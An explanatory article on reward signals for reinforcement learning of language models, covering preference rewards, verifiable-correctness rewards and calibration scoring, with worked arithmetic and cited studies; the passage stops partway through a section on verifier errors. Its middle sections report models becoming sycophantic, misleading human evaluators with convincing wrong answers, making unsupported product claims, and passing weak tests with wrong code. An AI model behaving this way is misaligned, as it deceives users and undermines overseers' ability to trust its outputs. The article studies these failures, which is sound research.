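# Human preference, verifiable correctness and calibrated probability as reward signals in reinforcement learning

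## How a reward trains a language model, and three things it can reward

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it to predict a very large amount of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not very useful as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model again, in a phase called post-training. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

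The reward is a score for the model's output. A developer can reward answers that people prefer, answers that pass an automatic check, or stated probabilities that match how often the model is right. A model can do very well by one of these measures and badly by the others.

### From a score to a changed model

Researchers call the model under training the policy. For every prompt x it defines a probability distribution over outputs y, written π_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The reward R(x, y) is a single number for a whole output. Training looks for the parameters that give the highest expected reward:

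J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from a set of prompts and y sampled from π_θ.

Training a language model with a reward is simpler than most reinforcement learning. A robot takes many actions, and each one changes the situation in which it takes the next. In the standard setting for language models, as Lambert describes it, an episode consists of one prompt, one complete answer and one reward.

The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate a human opinion or a test program with respect to θ. The policy gradient gets round this, because it needs only the derivative of the model's own log-probabilities:

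∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

The term ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that output y becomes more probable, and R(x, y) sets how far to move. Training repeatedly samples outputs, scores them, and shifts the parameters accordingly. The formula does not include how the model arrived at an answer, so if the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

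In this raw form the method is noisy. If every reward happens to be positive, every sampled output gets a push upwards, and the model learns only from the differences in size between the pushes. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the prompt usually brings, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and cuts the noise. What remains is the advantage: how much better this answer did than usual. PPO, for years the usual algorithm, trains a second network to predict the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

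advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing by the number of answers in the group, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by one less gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) Every token gets the advantage of the answer it belongs to, so training raises the probability of tokens in the correct answer and lowers the probability of tokens in the wrong ones. GRPO stops pushing a token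 once its probability has moved by a set proportion in the intended direction.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the reward irrelevant, so rewarding a correct answer with 10 instead of 1 leaves the four advantages unchanged. It also gives more weight to prompts where most answers are right or most are wrong. With two correct answers out of four, the advantages are +1 and −1, compared with +1.73 for the single correct answer above. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, so a single correct answer would get an advantage of 7.94. Lambert describes a 2025 proposal to drop the division because of this bias. But without the division, a rare success on a hard problem counts for much less, even though it may be the most useful answer in the batch.

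### The penalty for drifting

Many recipes also charge the model for moving away from where it began. The objective becomes

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is an average, taken over the outputs of the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price.

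The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each output's original probability by exp(R/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose there are two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The better output ends up with probability 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1, and with no penalty its probability is 1. The penalty therefore keeps some of the original variety and discourages outputs that were very unlikely under the starting model, however high their reward.

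Staying close to the starting model matters because that model has abilities the reward does not measure, and because the reward is often an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of openly documented models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried penalty weights (β) from 0.1 down to 0.001 while training on school mathematics problems. A weaker penalty let the model drift further, and more drift typically went with lower average scores across all their evaluations, although one group of runs showed the opposite. By 2026, according to Lambert, many developers who train on automatically checked answers switch the penalty off entirely.

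### One reply, judged three ways

A user might ask a language model whether a small-town bridge opened in year A or year B. Given the model's incomplete evidence from training, A has a 0.7 probability of being right. The model replies, "A, and I am about 70% sure."

One thing a reward can measure is whether people like the reply. Developers show human raters pairs of answers, record which one they choose, and train a reward model to predict the choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. A rater who does not know when the bridge opened has to judge by other things, such as tone, clarity and how assured the reply sounds, and may well prefer an unhedged "A".

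A reward can measure whether the reply is correct. A verifier, a procedure that compares the answer with a reference, returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Across many questions like this one, answering A earns 1 in 70% of cases. The words "about 70% sure" do not affect this reward, so the model would have earned the same if it had claimed certainty.

A single question cannot show whether a stated probability is sound. If the bridge turns out to have opened in the other year, 0.7 could still have been the correct figure given the evidence. The figure is sound if seven in ten of all the answers to which the model attaches 70% are correct. Answers like "B, and I am about 30% sure" pass the same test if three in ten are correct, even though the other seven are wrong.

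The training loop is the same whether the developer rewards human preference, verifiable correctness or calibrated probability. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) write the objectives for preference and correctness as expected rewards that differ in the reward function R. For preference, R is a reward model, and for correctness, it is an indicator that equals 1 when the answer matches the reference. A score for the model's stated probability can also serve as R.

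### Measuring whether a probability is sound

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own answer being correct. The model may put it in words, as above, or researchers may compute it from the probabilities of the tokens. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Here are ten invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
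| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |

The model is overconfident in both rows. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, each for half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The result depends on the choice of groups, since overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out.

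The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all answers without grouping them. Lower is better. At confidence 0.9, the four correct answers contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81, for a total of 0.85. At 0.6, the two correct answers contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 1.40. The sum over all ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Forecasters value it because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that they get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

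AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the order of the confidences, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. The AUROC for the ten answers is 0.71.

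These measures can disagree sharply. The table compares the model above with three others, each on ten answers.

| Confidence stated | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 on the same two groups | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on every answer | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

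The model in the last row is the most accurate of the four but has the worst calibration. It is right 90% of the time but states a confidence of only 50%. The model in the third row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust, because it always states the base rate, its overall share of correct answers. It has a better ECE than the overconfident model in the first row but a worse Brier score, because the first model's confidence, though too high, tends to be higher when its answer is right.

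Both faults occur in real models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from each of three models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that includes a Brier penalty. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, roughly a move towards the third row of the table. That model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. Their explanation is that policy-gradient training can only reinforce outputs that the model samples, and this model hardly ever sampled a low confidence.

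### Where the three rewards came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human preferences, its modern form. It used Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and an agent was trained using those predictions as its reward. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a скill whose reward is hard to write by hand. According to Lambert, researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, then to summarising and following instructions, and OpenAI named it as the training method when it announced ChatGPT in 2022.

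Rewarding correct answers is an old idea in reinforcement learning, and several groups had tried it on language models before Lambert and colleagues named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. They kept the RLHF objective, replaced the reward model with a checking function, and trained on about 30,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems with known answers or instructions whose fulfilment a program can test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the approach famous. Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to an updated edition of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer pipeline for the finished model, including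 a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness that brought back preference rewards.

Scoring rules are much older than either. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) for the US Weather Bureau, where meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast. For decades people used such scores to evaluate forecasts after the event. Between 2024 and 2026 researchers began to use them as rewards for language models, often on top of RLVR. Wang and colleagues compare five methods that reward calibration. Four train correctness and confidence together. The fifth, ReDoubt, starts from a model already trained with RLVR and trains only its confidence, without changing its reasoning.

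## Human preference as a reward

A preference reward is based on raters' choices between pairs of answers. A choice doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is, or whether either answer is good. The reward model must still learn from these choices to score any answer, including those no person will ever read.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between choices and scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, and that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Researchers usually write the strength as p = e^r, as Lambert explains, where the score r can be any number. The formula then becomes

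P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer instead of a probability for each possible next token. Developers train it on pairs for which they know the rater's choice, and minimise the log loss

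loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training adjusts the scores most on pairs where the answer the rater rejected scores higher.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing how well they fit the data. In practice one network scores all prompts, so these constants probably don't vary wildly, but no human judgement determines them. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. A score of zero has no fixed meaning either. When both answers are wrong, the one that raters dislike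 less still gets the higher score.

When raters disagree, the gap between the two responses' scores reflects how they split. If 70% of raters pick A, the average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.7, which makes the gap ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. A 60% majority gives 0.41 and a 95% majority gives 2.94. If everyone picks A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so only the limits of the data and the training stop the gap from growing. The reward model therefore estimates the probability that raters prefer A, rather than the probability that A is correct.

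The gap therefore measures how many raters agree, which can differ greatly from how much the issue matters. Suppose one answer contains an ugly formatting error, which 95% of raters hold against it, and another recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, which only 60% notice. The formatting error lowers the reward by 2.94 points and the wrong dose by 0.41.

### What training does with the scores

The best policy under a drift penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt, so the free constants don't affect this policy.

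Training preserves a split among raters less well. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, purely as a matter of taste, with nobody thinking long answers are wrong. The starting model writes each kind half the time. At β = 1, the trained model writes short answers 60% of the time, matching the raters. At β = 0.5, it writes them 69% of the time, and at β = 0.1, 98% of the time, so long answers almost disappear.

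The same arithmetic applies when raters prefer a false answer. Suppose a user wrongly says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model usually corrects this, but 62% of raters would choose an answer that agrees with the user over a polite correction, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5.

| Answer | Score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
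| Polite correction | 1.0 | 60% | 68.6% | 65.8% | 3.9% |
| Blunt correction | 0 | 30% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Agreement | 1.5 | 10% | 18.8% | 29.8% | 96.1% |

The share of agreement grows throughout gentle training, and agreement becomes dominant when the penalty is weak. The training still looks successful here because polite corrections become more common and blunt ones rarer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for such shifts. If a behaviour has a share p of the starting model's answers, training changes that share by

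p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. For agreement at β = 1 in the table, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (4.48 − 2.15) / 2.38 = 0.088, which takes it from 10% to 18.8%. The factor p(1 − p) matters too. A model that hardly ever endorses false claims to begin with gives the training little to amplify.

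Because the averages are of exp(r/β) and not of r, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time. Its corrections all score 1. Nine in ten of its agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten contains a phrase that the reward model overrates, and scores 3. Corrections have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.3. Training with β = 2 lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 45%, but training with β = 0.5 raises it to 85%.

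This reversal is typical of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for gets worse. Erroneously high scores are most likely on answers unlike any that the raters compared, and optimisation moves the policy towards those answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites a case from 2023 in which researchers trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and got longer answers of lower quality. A developer who notices the padding can stop the training or fix the reward, but faults that people don't notice are a bigger problem.

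### What raters' choices measure

The score estimates which answer these raters would choose, given their instructions, the time they had and what they knew. Whether an answer is true affects the score only as far as raters can tell and care.

Suppose one answer is correct but hedged and another is wrong but confident. A share k of raters check the facts and choose the correct answer. The rest judge by tone and choose the confident answer three times in four. The correct answer then wins with probability k + (1 − k)/4, which exceeds one half only if more than a third of raters check. If 30% check, the wrong answer gets the higher score, but only by 0.10. If the model is equally likely to give either answer before training, training with β = 0.1 would still make it give the wrong one 73% of the time.

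Training on human preferences can make a model more truthful when its faults are easy to spot, such as ignoring the question or contradicting a document the rater has at hand. The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and it invented facts less often. The demonstrations may account for part of this improvement. InstructGPT still made up facts at times, missed false premises in users' instructions, and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

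Even raters who can check the facts don't always choose the correct answer. Shapira and colleagues describe two reasons raters might favour agreement with a mistaken user. A rater may share the mistake, or may recognise it and still choose the answer that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment. Extra time and access to sources would help with shared mistakes, but a rater who prefers kindness to correction needs different instructions.

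### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is when a model tells users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) made it a standard worry about RLHF. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

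To test whether human choices were the cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowd-workers' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression predicted the human choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised it.

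Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and paired a persuasive sycophantic reply with a correction. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples, and so about as persuasive as the model could make it.

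Optimising against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. One method was best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. With N up to 32, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model more often repeated misattributions and slanted its feedback towards the user's tastes. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so RLHF cannot be the only cause.

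Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta present the strongest challenge to the simple account that raters like flattery and models learn to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to judge the validity of users' claims and how far each answer endorsed them in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. The model's judgments matched those of human reviewers on more than 90% of test items. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

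| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right. This weakens the claim that raters generally want flattery, but I don't think it rules out that preference data rewards flattery.

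Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on many cases of deserved agreement can still learn the simpler rule that agreement earns reward. A modest preference can also have large effects when the drift penalty is weak. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, close to the 62% in the Great Wall example.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the bias in the reward models themselves. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their theory predicts. This may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed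 results, since the same reward model can favour agreement on some questions and correction on others.

They also conjecture that the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour answers that share it. The +23.4% figure for Chatbot Arena, where users do this, fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

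Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim. The smallest λ that keeps training from increasing sycophancy is β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the Great Wall example with β = 1, λ is 0.74 and agreement stays at 10%. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a detector that recognises agreement, including implicit agreement, and must know which of the users' claims are false. Shapira and colleagues proved that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, but did not train a model with it.

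One suggestion is that feedback from explicit rules or from other models might avoid the raters' biases altogether. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this depends on the rules. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as the judge. The judge's grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised these values. The effect is small, and they deliberately chose values likely to produce it.

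The best-known case outside the laboratory is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes the updated model as so flattering that it became unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account among reports that attribute such lapses to overweighting short-term preference signals in post-training. OpenAI's account is a diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled comparison.

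### Answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model more correct or only better at seeming correct. They chose two tasks with known answers: programming problems and two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

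| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

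Approval rose in every case, while correctness hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not putting in less effort.

The trained question-answering model became better at arguing for wrong answers. It invented more convincing evidence, and it no longer defended one option at the start of a reply and the other at the end. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

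The programming result did not involve a reward model learned from human choices. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they used the two simplest tests available as a stand-in for human evaluation. This row therefore shows the effect of a weak check that resembles a hurried rater. In a further experiment, they rewarded true correctness instead. The models became more correct and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the weak reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

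These were small models, and the time limits were tight. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar pattern in a setting where users cannot check the assistant's claims at all. It studied shopping assistants based on Llama models, before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. A user asks for a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information may show that the cheapest item has the feature, show that it doesn't, or not cover it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B claimed the item had it.

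| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each situation was equally common in the test, so 73% of the assistant's positive claims before RLHF were supported by what it knew. After RLHF, 39% were, hardly more than the 33% for an assistant that always says yes. Even so, the share of replies with a top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

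The training seems to have changed the assistant's claims more than its internal beliefs. Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and used the probability of its first token as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between that belief and the claim the model made to the user. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs perfectly, and 1 means the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

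They also counted rhetorical faults such as paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, and found more of them after RLHF. These counts are less reliable because a language model did the labelling and the people who checked it agreed poorly about what qualified. The estimated harm of paltering to the quality of users' purchases also rose after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale.

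### Stated confidence

Preference training can make a model's probabilities less accurate without changing any of its answers. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and these are also the chances that each is right. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.5, training with β = 0.1 raises the probability of A to 0.997, even though A is still right only 70% of the time.

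*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies the confidence that models put into words. It cites two earlier works for the finding that RLHF leaves models overconfident. One is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plots the model's calibration before and after post-training. Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Models that had been through preference training gave mostly high ratings, while their predecessors' ratings were more spread out.

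Leng and colleagues traced this to the reward models. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard reward-model benchmark, and randomly attached high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence ratings. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, the reward models clearly favoured the copy with the high rating, even if the benchmark marks that answer as rejected. Preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence ratings, so the bias probably carries over from something else, perhaps a preference for an assured tone.

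Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It uses four versions of each pair, in which the chosen and the rejected answer each appear with high and with low confidence, and the loss

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

The reward model learns to reward confidence in good answers and penalize it in bad ones. PPO training then proceeds as usual.

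The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence rating, scores the bare answer, and compares this score r with a running average of recent scores. If r is at least the average, the reward becomes r + γ, and otherwise r − γ, where

γ = 0.5 × |r| × (s − 0.5)

and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 2 when the average is 1 earns 2.4 with a confidence of 0.9, and 1.7 with a confidence of 0.2. If the average is 3, the same answer earns 1.6 and 2.3.

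The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned before answering, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA).

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA ECE | CommonsenseQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.548 | 0.437 | 0.51 | 0.710 | 0.193 | 0.62 |
| Plain PPO | 0.739 | 0.257 | 0.52 | 0.736 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
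| PPO-M | 0.770 | 0.191 | 0.55 | 0.735 | 0.156 | 0.58 |

In this table, plain PPO lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B in five of six comparisons across three datasets and two styles of prompting, although Leng and colleagues write that it makes calibration worse. For Mistral 7B, it raised ECE in five of six, mostly by very little. The accuracy column explains Llama's improvement. On GSM8K, Llama's ECE is almost equal to its error rate both before and after PPO, as one would expect from a model that gives near-certain confidence every time. Its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

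PPO-M reduces the overconfidence without lowering scores on a general test of conversation, but much of it remains. On GSM8K, the model's average confidence is still about 96%, while only 77% of its answers are correct. On CommonsenseQA, its ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. PPO-C also lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA, from 0.173 to 0.129 when the model answered without reasoning first.

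PPO-C can reward overconfidence because its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s. A model that estimates a 0.7 probability of scoring above average gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 1, not 0.7. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts through its running average, although the reward model was trained on human choices between responses to the same prompt.

Neither method needs an answer key, so both are easy to add to existing RLHF, but neither checks whether an answer is true. If raters chose a wrong answer over a right one, PPO-M trains the reward model to favour high confidence in the wrong one.

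## Verifiable correctness as a reward

A correctness reward puts an automatic check where the raters were. For a prompt x and an output y,

R(x, y) = 1 if the verifier accepts y, and 0 if it does not.

The expected reward is therefore the probability that the verifier accepts the model's output. Raising this probability is the same as raising accuracy only if the verifier accepts every correct answer and no wrong one, which hardly any verifier does.

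Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the verifier, and the verifier rejects the other 60%. Under a drift penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. If the penalty is weak, the rejected outputs almost disappear, so accuracy rises from 30% to about 75% and the rate of undetected errors rises from 10% to about 25%.

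### What a pass shows

| Verifier | What a pass shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | The final answer is written like the one in the key | The reasoning, and whether the key is right |
| Symbolic equality | The final answer equals the key as a mathematical expression | The reasoning, and whether the key is right |
| Unit tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Every other input |
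| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement means what the problem's author intended |
| Event that later resolves | The predicted event happened | Whether the prediction was reasonable given the evidence at the time |

Checkers that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a probability problem whose answer key is 448/15625. The model answers 0.028672, and an exact match rejects it even though the two numbers are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. But these checkers recognise only 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35–58%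 on general science questions.

Symbolic comparison should recognize equivalent answers written in different forms, but its accuracy depends heavily on the settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the answer key. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

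Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair real software, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Adding tests helps only if they are good, and tests written by language models for such repairs were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the reference repair.

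A proof checker such as Lean is much less likely to accept faulty logic, so the main weakness becomes the translation of the problem into formal language. For instance, if the formal statement has contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them and the proof is trivial. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five proof benchmarks with 4,833 findings, including vacuous statements that are trivial to prove and faulty ones that are impossible to prove.

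Some answers can be checked only after an outcome is known. A prediction about next month's election, for example, can be checked once officials count the votes. The model cannot change the result with clever phrasing, although a badly worded question can leave the correct answer open to dispute. However, the reward arrives late and depends partly on luck. A model that answers "yes" about an event with a 30% chance still earns the reward three times in ten.

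When a program can't check the answers, developers often use a language model as the verifier, which brings back some of the weaknesses of human raters. Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a language model on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

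### How much random error training can take

Two rates describe a verifier's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Youden's J combines them:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate.
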